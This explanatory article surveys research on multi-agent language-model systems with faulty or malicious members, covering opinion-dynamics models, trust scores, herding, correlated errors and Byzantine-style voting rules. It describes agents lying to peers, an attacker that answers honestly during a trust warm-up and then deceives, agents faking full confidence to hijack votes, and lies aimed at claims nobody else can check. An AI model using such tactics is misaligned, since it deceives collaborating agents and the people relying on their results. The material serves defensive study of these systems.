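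Suppose three agents in the release example discuss whether the new version is safe to ship, and a belief of 1 means certainty that it is. The test agent is faulty and stays at 1 whatever it hears. The coding and security agents both start at 0. They have no attachment to their first opinions (*γ* = 0), they give half the weight to their current belief (*α* = 0.5), and they weight their two neighbours equally. They start at the same value and follow the same rule, so they always share a belief, *x*, and

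new *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.5(0.5 × 1 + 0.5*x*) = 0.25 + 0.75*x*.

Their belief that the release is safe rises from 0 to 0.25, then 0.44, then 0.58. After three rounds, both think the release is more likely safe than not, and after ten their belief is 0.94. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and nothing moves them back toward their original view, so they end up agreeing completely with the test agent even though it has offered no evidence.

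Abedini and colleagues prove that this happens in any connected group with one immovable agent, if the others give some weight to their neighbours and are not attached to their first opinions. Giving the immovable agent a low weight delays the result but doesn't change it.

A little stubbornness does change it. If the two honest agents have *γ* = 0.2, the update becomes

new *x* = 0.8(0.25 + 0.75*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6*x*,

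which settles at 0.5. The original opinion now pulls against the test agent in every round, and the two forces balance.

### Do language models follow the equation?

Abedini and colleagues had groups of agents discuss 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool. After each round, every agent reported how likely it thought each option was to be correct. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer. They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. The agents talked in ordinary language, without a formal voting rule, and the researchers afterwards fitted the equation to the probabilities the agents had reported.

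The fitted equation accounted for 85–98% of the variation in beliefs over ten rounds, depending on the model and the type of question. It fitted Gemini best and Ministral worst. When the researchers fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it accounted for 77–97%.

This is a surprisingly good result for such a simple equation. The prediction test is easier than it sounds, though, because the discussions usually settled within ten rounds. A forecast that nothing would change after round 7 might also have done well. The equation also reduces an argument to a weight. An agent that shows the others a log with three failed tests should change their opinions more than one that repeats its own opinion, but the equation can't represent that difference unless the weights change.

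### Three ways to protect the group

According to the equation, the honest agents can hold out better if they are more stubborn, if there are more of them, or if they give the attacker less weight. The example shows how much each change might help. With *γ* = 0.2, the two honest agents settled at 0.5. Changing one thing at a time gives the following:

- If their stubbornness rises to 0.5, they settle at 0.20.
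- If there are five honest agents instead of two, all weighting their neighbours equally, they settle at 0.29.
- If they give the test agent 10% of their neighbour weight instead of 50%, they settle at 0.17.

Abedini and colleagues took questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker, then measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one when the attacker was present. Instructing the honest agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive generally lowered this rate, but had little effect with Ministral. Increasing the group from four agents to eight also lowered it in most cases.

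The first two remedies have drawbacks. Every extra agent costs money to run, and a stubborn agent also resists good corrections. If the coding agent itself has misread the log, for example, it should accept correction from the other agents. Lowering the attacker's weight avoids this problem, but the group has to know which agent is the attacker.

### Adjusting trust as the discussion runs

In the third remedy, the system's owner tests each agent on questions whose answers the owner already knows, and gives it a trust score based on the results. Agents see the score next to each message and follow the answer with the most trust behind it, even if most agents prefer another. This is milder than using a detector to remove an untrustworthy agent, because the agent can keep sending messages.

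Abedini and colleagues tested two ways of setting the scores. In the "warm-up" version, each agent answers ten questions alone, and its score is the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets 80% right therefore scores 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In the "random updates" version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner adjusts the scores on a random 20% of questions as the work goes on. The researchers also combined the two, and tested an attacker that answers honestly during the warm-up and starts lying afterwards. The table gives the share of honest agents that the attacker turned from right to wrong:

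| Attacker | Defence | Ministral 3 | Qwen3 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lies | None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always lies | Random updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always lies | Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Honest in warm-up | Warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Honest in warm-up | Both | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up worked for every model against the simple attacker, but it was much worse than no defence against the patient one. The patient attacker earned a high score, and the other agents then followed it, as instructed. With GPT-OSS, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 95%.

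Continuing to update the scores undid most of the damage, but for three of the five models the patient attacker still did better than the simple attacker did with no defence in place. An attacker that lied only about one important decision would be even harder to catch, since the owner's test questions might never cover it. The defence also needs questions with known answers, which a coordinator has for test results but rarely for a judgement such as whether a design is secure.

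### The coordinator as a single point of failure

The same study shows what happens when the faulty agent is in the middle. In a star-shaped team, a central agent (the hub) talks to all the others, and they talk only to it. Suppose the hub in the example never moves from 1 and the other agents have *γ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.5. Each of them then follows

new *x* = 0.8(0.5*x* + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 + 0.4*x*,

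and settles at 0.67. Adding more honest agents makes no difference to this figure, because none of them can hear the others. In a group of six where everyone talks to everyone, the honest agents settled at 0.29.

In the experiments with six agents, an attacker at the hub of a star made 65% of honest agents switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The rate was 33% when all agents could talk to each other, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. A star is therefore the safest of these arrangements if the faulty agent is a worker, but the most dangerous if it is the coordinator.

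This fits with a smaller test by Huang and colleagues, who put the fault in the agent that hands out tasks instead of the one that does them. In one of their flat systems, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker. In a linear system, the scores were 22.0 and 26.8.

Coordinators also fail without an attacker. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes 1,379 failed runs to a moderator or hierarchy. This category is broad and includes 856 runs in which the group drifted or kept changing direction. But in 348 runs, the moderator or supervisor failed to follow up on problems, and in 219, the final step produced a wrong answer even though the agents had supplied useful signals.

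A team can keep the benefit of central checking and reduce this risk by letting other agents get evidence without going through the coordinator. In the release example, the deployment agent could read the result directly from the test program and refuse to deploy if any test had failed. A faulty coordinator could still delay the release but could no longer get a broken version shipped by falsely reporting success.

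### Planted bugs are easier to fix than natural ones

Planting faults lets researchers control what goes wrong, but the results can depend heavily on which faults they plant. *OrchestraBench* (2026) acknowledges this more openly than most papers. In its experiment, each stage of a calculation used the previous stage's result, so the design partly determined how far an error spread. The experiment also used a single Claude agent for the stages rather than a team of separate agents. The agent recovered well from hidden errors when the researchers gave it a trusted copy of the earlier result, but hardly at all when they didn't.

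A more worrying sign in the results from McAllister and colleagues is that, with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the fixer gave no net improvement on the mistakes the model made by itself. The honest team failed 26 of 164 problems without the fixer and 27 with it. In the saboteur's team, the fixer cut failures by about half, from 65 to 31.

This is probably because every agent in the team used the same model. Another copy of the model can find a saboteur's bug because the model knows how to write that code correctly. A natural bug often comes from something the model doesn't know, so the copy checking the code doesn't know it either. High recovery rates from planted faults are good evidence about sabotage, but they probably overstate how well a team will catch its own unintentional errors. A better test would be to plant mistakes that the team's model had made in earlier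 work and check whether the other agents found them.

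## Experiments on how well agents judge their peers

When Abedini and colleagues protected a group from a lying agent, the system's owner first tested the agents and gave each one a trust score. Without such scores, an agent has to work out from its peers' messages which of them to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports two tests of how well the company's Claude models do this, and an experiment on whether it helps to put one agent in charge.

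### One lying scout among four

In the scout test, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts. Each reports on part of the world, such as the speed of a route, and the parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decisions. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but eventually a false report contradicts an honest one.

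Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, while "learn who lies" ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. A single contradiction would not be enough, because it does not show which of the two scouts is wrong.

Suppose three scouts report that traffic on the northern route moves at 60 km/h, a fourth lies and says 20, and all four report 55 for the southern route. The average for the northern route is 50, so an agent using "trust everyone" picks the slower southern route. An agent using "learn who lies" drops the 20 and picks the northern one.

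Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85% of the time, even as the liar lied more often. The accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that learns who lies.

The test is fairly easy for the listener because there is only one liar, it doesn't argue, its reports overlap with honest ones, and it doesn't save its lies for the most important decision.

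### Facts that only one agent has

The other test uses what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discuss two options and then vote on which to choose. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are split among them. If the options are job candidates, for instance, all four agents might know that candidate A has more experience, while only one knows that A invented a qualification.

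Anthropic ran 400 cases for each model. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of cases, compared with only 17–36% for groups of the other models. Chance can't explain a gap this large over that many cases. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the facts were sufficient and the groups failed to use them. Most groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option.

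A group can fail this test in two ways. The agent with the decisive fact may never mention it, or it may mention the fact but then defer to the others when they all seem to agree. The vote alone doesn't show which happened. Asking every agent for its facts before the discussion starts would help only with the first problem.

### Why more suspicion can't fix both

An agent fails the scout test by trusting a lone source too much and the hidden-profile test by trusting one too little. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less suspicious would improve one result and worsen the other.

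A small calculation shows the conflict. Suppose an agent gives any lone report a weight *w*, where 1 is full trust and 0 is none. In the route example, it picks the faster northern route only if

(3 × 60 + 20*w*) / (3 + *w*) > 55, which means *w* < 0.43.

Now suppose the shared facts favour candidate A by 2 points, and a fact known to only one agent favours B by 3. B is the better candidate, but the group picks B only if 3*w* > 2, or *w* > 0.67. No single weight gives the right answer in both this case and the previous one. With a milder lie or a more decisive fact, some weight would work in both cases, but the agent can't know that in advance.

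The two cases differ in what the other agents could see. The liar contradicts scouts that observed the same road, while the lone fact about a candidate contradicts nobody because the other agents had no information on that point. An agent can therefore be suspicious of a report that conflicts with other direct observations and take a report seriously if it adds something new. In the release example, if only the security agent reports a hole in the code, the silence of agents that never looked for one is not evidence against the report.

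A liar could exploit this rule by lying only about things nobody else has seen. For such claims, the coordinator needs evidence it can check, such as the line of code with the hole.

Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that models can learn to tell the cases apart. Anthropic also compares the problem with human institutions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness, and agents have few equivalent institutions.

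### Naming one agent chief executive

If agents are poor at deciding whom to follow, a designer can tell them. Anthropic tried this with groups of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the agents in a group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams and work together. It gave others a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers. In the rest, it made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

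The instructions made little difference. The games were bad in all three versions, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most of these changes were never merged. Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents also worked on each other's files.

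This is weak evidence against hierarchies, because a modest benefit is hard to see when every game goes badly. The title of chief executive also gave an agent the right to assign work but no better knowledge of whose work was good. In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues found resilient, by contrast, the higher-level agent could compare several answers to the same problem.

### Do groups defer to their best member?

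A group could also give authority to whichever member knows most. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of four agents do this. The agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

Some of the problems came from research on human teams. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their importance for survival. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking, then measured how far the team's ranking was from NASA's. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 82% larger when they did. That difference is well within the margin of error, so identifying the expert didn't help. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their best member once they know who it is.

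The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the team was on the sunlit side of the Moon and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent praised the argument and then proposed a compromise that moved the heater up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon task (compromise had a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the gap), and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The gap also grew as teams went from two agents to eight.

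The results of the paper's other experiment are more encouraging than its title suggests. Teams of different models answered 100 questions from each of five standard tests. A team that "knew the expert" had been told which member was strongest on each question.

| Test | Best single model | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert known | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
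| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short by up to 41.1%, measured against the last column, which is the score a team would get if it picked a right answer whenever any member had one. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored within two points of the best single model on four of the tests and about ten points below it on maths. Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four tests, though a difference of a few points means little with 100 questions.

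So these teams did defer to some extent, possibly because a question with a single answer leaves less room for compromise than a ranking. The difference may instead come from the models, since the ranking experiments used older and weaker ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A coordinator rarely knows which agent is strongest on each question. If it did, it could send the question to that agent and skip the discussion.

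Compromise can limit the harm a saboteur does. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered, because the team diluted the saboteur's opinion just as it had diluted the expert's. Abedini and colleagues found that a stubborn agent did much more harm, but they used multiple-choice questions, where an agent that gives way ends up with a wrong answer rather than a slightly worse ranking.

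### Following the crowd

Agents may also judge an option by how many peers chose it. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. They gave the titles of 48 new songs to 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

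For each model, one population of agents chose without seeing anyone else's choices. In eight populations, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far. In another eight, the most recommended songs also came first in the list. The researchers then measured how far the crowd had pulled the results away from the independent choices, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum over all songs of

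*p* × log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a song's share of recommendations when agents could see the counts and *q* is its share when they couldn't.

On average, the divergence was about nine times the human level when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also sorted. These ratios overstate the effect because divergence grows faster than the shift in choices. If two songs are equally popular, a crowd that moves the split by 10 points, to 60–40, produces a divergence of 0.02, while one that moves it by 30 points, to 80–20, produces 0.19. A ninefold divergence therefore means a shift roughly three times as large.

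More worryingly, the models' mistakes tended to last. In the human data, later choices moved back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 populations. When the list was sorted, the models' choices moved back almost not at all on average, and in all 13 models the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did.

More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level with a sorted list, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. People in Music Lab also listened to recordings and could sample as many songs as they liked, so the comparison with humans is rough.

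*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed an agent among seven peers and varied how many of them disagreed with a wrong answer. When none did, small models went along with it 27.8% of the time and large ones 7.1%. One dissenter did not help the small models (29.2%), but four dissenters, a majority, cut the rate to 3.5%. The small models seem to have been following the majority, whereas people often need only one ally to resist the group.

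Agents may also hide their disagreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 16 of the 20 agents in each discussion privately opposed a social norm, yet 64–94% of these dissenters supported it in public, depending on the model. The researchers assigned these private beliefs, so agents may be less ready to give up conclusions they reached themselves. Still, a coordinator that needs independent opinions should collect them before the agents talk.

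Other experiments found the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding among investors and found that AI agents followed the crowd less than people did. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 communities of agents and found that discussion made them more accurate on maths questions, because agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence. On political statements, which have no correct answer, discussion often moved the group towards the political right.

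*The Troy Moment* (2026) describes groups of recent models working on software. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code or the test themselves before endorsing it. Nobody planted a false claim in these runs, so they don't measure how often the agents would have caught one.

These results are compatible if agents follow the majority mainly when they have no better way to judge an answer. An agent with the right answer can use a proof or a test to convince the others, but it can't do this when the question asks for a song title.

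But agents can misjudge a claim even when they have access to the evidence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that read the same feed, which contained a rumour based on an unverified link between pieces of evidence. The groups accepted the rumour more than half the time, whether they took a majority vote or used a judge that could read the original material. Several agents could explain the conclusion differently and still rely on the same unverified link.

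### How often models make the same mistake

Agents that never communicate can also agree on a wrong answer, because their models have learned similar things. In one of Anthropic's early runs of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop".

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues also studied a leaderboard with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. This agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher when they shared a basic design. Choosing a checker from another company therefore removes only a small part of the agreement on wrong answers.

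Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, their votes are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. The nine judges in that study had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among these models could have answered those problems correctly. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key could also make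 every model appear wrong.

Models' errors also overlap on tasks other than exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, though from earlier research on other questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, which neither kind of judge could have known.

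### Using one model to check another

Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade other models by comparing answers with their own. The grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of weaker models. It also marks down stronger models when they correctly answer questions that it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of worker and checker on questions with known answers.

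Suppose the coordinator in the release example believes that 5% of the test agent's reports are false, and asks a second agent to review each report. The reviewer approves 95% of true reports. If it also approves 10% of false ones, the chance that an approved report is false is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0055, or about 0.6%.

With 600 minutes at stake, the expected loss is about 3 minutes, so a ten-minute rerun of the tests is no longer worthwhile. But if the two agents tend to misread logs in the same way, the reviewer might approve half of the false reports. An approved report would then have a 2.7% chance of being false, and the expected loss would be 16 minutes, so the coordinator should rerun the tests despite the approval.

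An objection from the same reviewer is much more useful. If the reviewer rejects a report, the chance that the report is false rises from 5% to about 34%, which easily justifies a rerun. A coordinator can therefore use a similar model to find problems, as long as it doesn't treat a lack of objections as proof that there are no problems.

Mixing models still has some value. In Chen's tests, a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from a single model when the quality was about the same. Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* that debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard questions than one copy working alone. But giving the reviewer different evidence is likely to help more than giving it a different model. The reviewer should read the raw test log and record its own count of failures before it sees the test agent's summary.

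## Experiments with voting and consensus rules for language models

When several agents answer the same question, a system needs a way to combine their answers into one. Classical consensus protocols guarantee agreement only if every honest participant follows the procedure exactly. Language models do not reliably do this, so researchers have started to test how well groups of them agree and to design voting rules that suit them better.

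### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests groups of agents on a very simple task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of these starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

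The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small models from Alibaba, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Across 600 runs with no faulty agents, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. Groups of 4 succeeded more often (46.6%) than groups of 16 (33.3%). Warning the larger model that some agents might be malicious cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

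The researchers then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones, and even one faulty agent sharply reduced the success rate. The faulty agents were weaker than Byzantine ones because they had to send everyone the same message. Nearly all the failures were stalemates, in which the group ran out of rounds, and groups rarely stopped on a wrong value. A stalemate is the better failure for a coordinator because it is easy to notice.

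When no agent is faulty, a few lines of ordinary code would solve this task every time, because all the agents see the same numbers and each could take the lowest. The agents failed because they didn't settle on any such rule. The experiment covered only two small models, so stronger ones may do better.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a rule applied by a program outside the agents. They used 15 honest agents running on an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The classical limit allows up to seven faulty agents alongside 15 honest ones. In one set of tests, with ten runs per case, the agents without this rule agreed 60% of the time with no faulty agents, 30% with two and 20% with four. When the program removed the six highest and six lowest numbers before the agents saw them, much as W-MSR does, they agreed every time.

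The filter kept working with more than seven faulty agents. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some behaviour by the faulty agents can prevent agreement. The faulty agents here pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an agent could get past the filter by naming values within the range of the honest agents' values.

It makes sense to leave the counting and trimming to ordinary code and use the models only where the task needs judgement.

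### Scoring answers without a leader

Most tasks need a good answer, not just one the group agrees on. In a protocol with a leader, the group votes on one proposal at a time. If several leaders in a row are faulty, the group has to start again after each one, which is slow when every attempt involves language models. The group may also accept a mediocre proposal because enough members think it is better than their own, even though another member has a much better one.

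Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, propose a leaderless design called DecentLLMs:

1. Several worker agents answer the question at the same time, without seeing one another's answers.
2. Each evaluator agent gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores. Each one combines all the scores for an answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the individual evaluators' scores.
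4. The answer with the highest combined score wins. The honest evaluators all have the same scores, so they all pick the same answer.

A geometric median moves less than an average when one evaluator gives an extreme score. In an example from the paper, eight honest evaluators scored the best answer between 66 and 100, and a faulty evaluator gave it 0. The average of the nine scores was 78.9, but the geometric median gave the answer 88.2.

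DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach an answer, however many agents were faulty. In simulations of the leader-based systems, the time rose steadily with each additional faulty leader. DecentLLMs also answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting.

The comparison of accuracy is weak because Jo and Park assumed which answer a leader-based vote would accept instead of running the vote. For example, they took the middle-ranked answer as the result of majority voting. Some evaluators, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, were also much stronger than the workers, which had at most 27 billion parameters. An obvious alternative would be to have the evaluators answer the questions themselves.

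To test the scoring, the researchers kept eight honest evaluators and added faulty ones that gave a bad answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system chose a good answer with up to six faulty evaluators. It failed with seven, even though the honest ones were still a majority.

In this example, the geometric median protected against only one more faulty evaluator than a plain average would have. In the published scores, the eight honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the bad one 181. Five faulty evaluators would raise the bad answer's total to 681, so an average would still pick the best answer, but a sixth would raise it to 781 and the average would pick the bad one. The bad answer was also easy to recognise, since the researchers made bad answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers.

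### Weighting votes by confidence

Another approach is to give more weight to agents that are surer of their answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, call their version CP-WBFT, short for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance. It works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
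2. Each agent looks at its neighbours' answers. If a neighbour has a higher confidence score, the agent adopts that neighbour's answer.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

The score can come from one of two probes. One is a prompt for the agent to state how confident it is. The other is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity while the model writes an answer to predict whether that answer is correct. The researchers trained the classifier on answers they had already marked right or wrong, and its predictions were right about 85% of the time on new maths questions.

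The paper's headline result comes from groups of seven agents, six of them faulty (85.7%). When every agent could hear all the others, the results were:

| Source of confidence | Task | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Group answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | Maths | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Agent's own statement | Safety | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| Classifier | Maths | 14% | 100% | 100% |
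| Classifier | Safety | 14% | 100% | 100% |

The safety questions tested whether agents could recognise that a question that sounds alarming, such as how to kill someone in a video game, may be harmless. The classifier also scored 100% in groups of 15 agents, 14 of them faulty.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the "faulty" agents were just weaker models, not agents built to mislead the others. The faulty agents ran GPT-3.5 Turbo where the honest ones ran GPT-4o mini, or Llama 3 where the honest ones ran Llama 3.1. In the first row, 70% of the agents, or about five out of seven, were right before they had exchanged anything, so a plain majority vote would often have worked too.

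Each test also used only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. In the classifier tests, exactly one agent in seven was right at the start, which suggests that the honest agent answered every question correctly and the classifier only had to identify that agent.

Asking agents for their confidence may have made the group less accurate. In an earlier test with the same models and safety questions, agents exchanged answers without confidence scores and the group was right on eight questions out of ten, compared with three when the scores were included.

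The shape of the network also mattered. With a faulty agent at the centre of a star, the classifier version still produced the right group answer every time, but only two of the seven agents ended up with it. A coordinator that collected every answer and score would get the right answer, but most of the agents would continue with a wrong one.

### Faked confidence and scoring by the receiver

An agent that claims a confidence of 1.0 beats any agent with lower confidence in step 2 of CP-WBFT. Zheng and colleagues have no defence against this when agents state their own confidence. They instruct agents to assess it honestly but report no test of an agent that doesn't. The classifier is harder to fool, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a dishonest agent's owner may control.

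Agents may also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. According to *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the way a coordinator allocates work can distort the confidence that agents report, much as a bidder may oversell itself to win a task. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that ignores stated confidence, so inflated scores have no effect, but the system can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one of the same type.

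Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, make the same criticism of CP-WBFT and propose that the agent receiving an answer should score it. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer, without the score, to its neighbours.
3. It works through the problem again and scores each answer it has received.
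4. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. *F* is the number of faulty neighbours it is prepared for.
5. It writes a new answer after reading the ones that are left, or keeps its old one if it still thinks that is right. It then goes back to step 2 for the next round.

Suppose *F* = 3 and an agent scores its own answer at 0.5 and its neighbours' answers at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. It discards only the answers scored 0.1 and 0.3, the two scores below its own. With its own answer at 0.75, it would also discard the one scored 0.7. W-MSR trims both ends because an unusually high number is as suspicious as an unusually low one, whereas SAC trims only the bottom because a high score means the receiver found the answer convincing. SAC also needs a well-connected network, under a condition similar to W-MSR's,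 so that discarding messages doesn't split the group.

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven. Each group had four agents with a strong model and three that were either weaker or malicious. The malicious agents always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows how often the strong agents were right before and after six rounds, when all the agents could hear one another:

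| Test | Strong model | Malicious agents | Before | After CP-WBFT | After SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| AIME 2025 (harder maths) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT 2025 (harder maths) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

A single lying agent was enough to ruin CP-WBFT. SAC prevented most of the damage, but in all four tests the strong agents did slightly worse after the discussion than before. In the last test, four of the seven agents initially answered every question correctly, so a plain majority vote on everyone's first answers would have scored 100%.

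SAC helped small models more than large ones. On 500 maths problems, the weaker agents' scores rose from 42% to 55% and the stronger agents' scores from 68% to 72%, despite one malicious agent.

The malicious agents' messages were easy for SAC to reject because they contained a weak model's answer to a different question. SAC also depends on the receiving agent's judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

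SAC doesn't guarantee a single decision either. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) argues that methods like SAC aren't consensus protocols in the classical sense. After SAC's last round, each agent has its own final answer, and two honest agents may still disagree. In the release example, something would still have to count the votes before the deployment agent could act.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

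According to the classical theorem, a group of seven can tolerate at most two faulty members. CP-WBFT appears to cope with six, but both results can be true because they concern different things.

The theorem concerns agreement on any value at all among agents that can rely only on one another's messages. If six of seven agents are faulty, this kind of agreement is trivial because the one honest agent has nobody to agree with. Zheng and colleagues instead measured whether the group's answer was *correct*, using questions that an agent could work out for itself. Their faulty agents also followed the procedure.

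In one of their maths questions, a farmer gets 5 litres of milk a day from each of 3 cows and needs to know how many more cows it would take to get 25 litres a day. Suppose the honest agent answers 2 with a confidence of 0.9, and the other six forget to subtract the cows the farmer already has and answer 5 with a confidence of 0.6. A majority vote gives 5. Under CP-WBFT, all six see an agent with a higher score and switch to 2, so the group gets the right answer.

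The method can tolerate six honest mistakes, but if one of the six agents lies and claims a confidence of 1.0, every other agent, including the honest one, switches to 5.

If the honest agent checks the answers itself, as in SAC, the false score has no effect. The agent can work out that three cows give 15 litres and two more give the other 10, and it can keep that answer however many agents disagree. But this protects only the honest agent's own answer. If the other six report 5 regardless, a coordinator that counts votes will still get 5, unless it can check the arithmetic too.

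The advantage disappears when the honest agent can't judge the answer. If the question is whether the security agent approved the release yesterday, and there is no signed record, being good at arithmetic or programming doesn't help. The honest agent can only rely on what the others say, as it must with a maths problem that is too hard for it. If the other six are lying, they add nothing to what the honest agent can work out alone.

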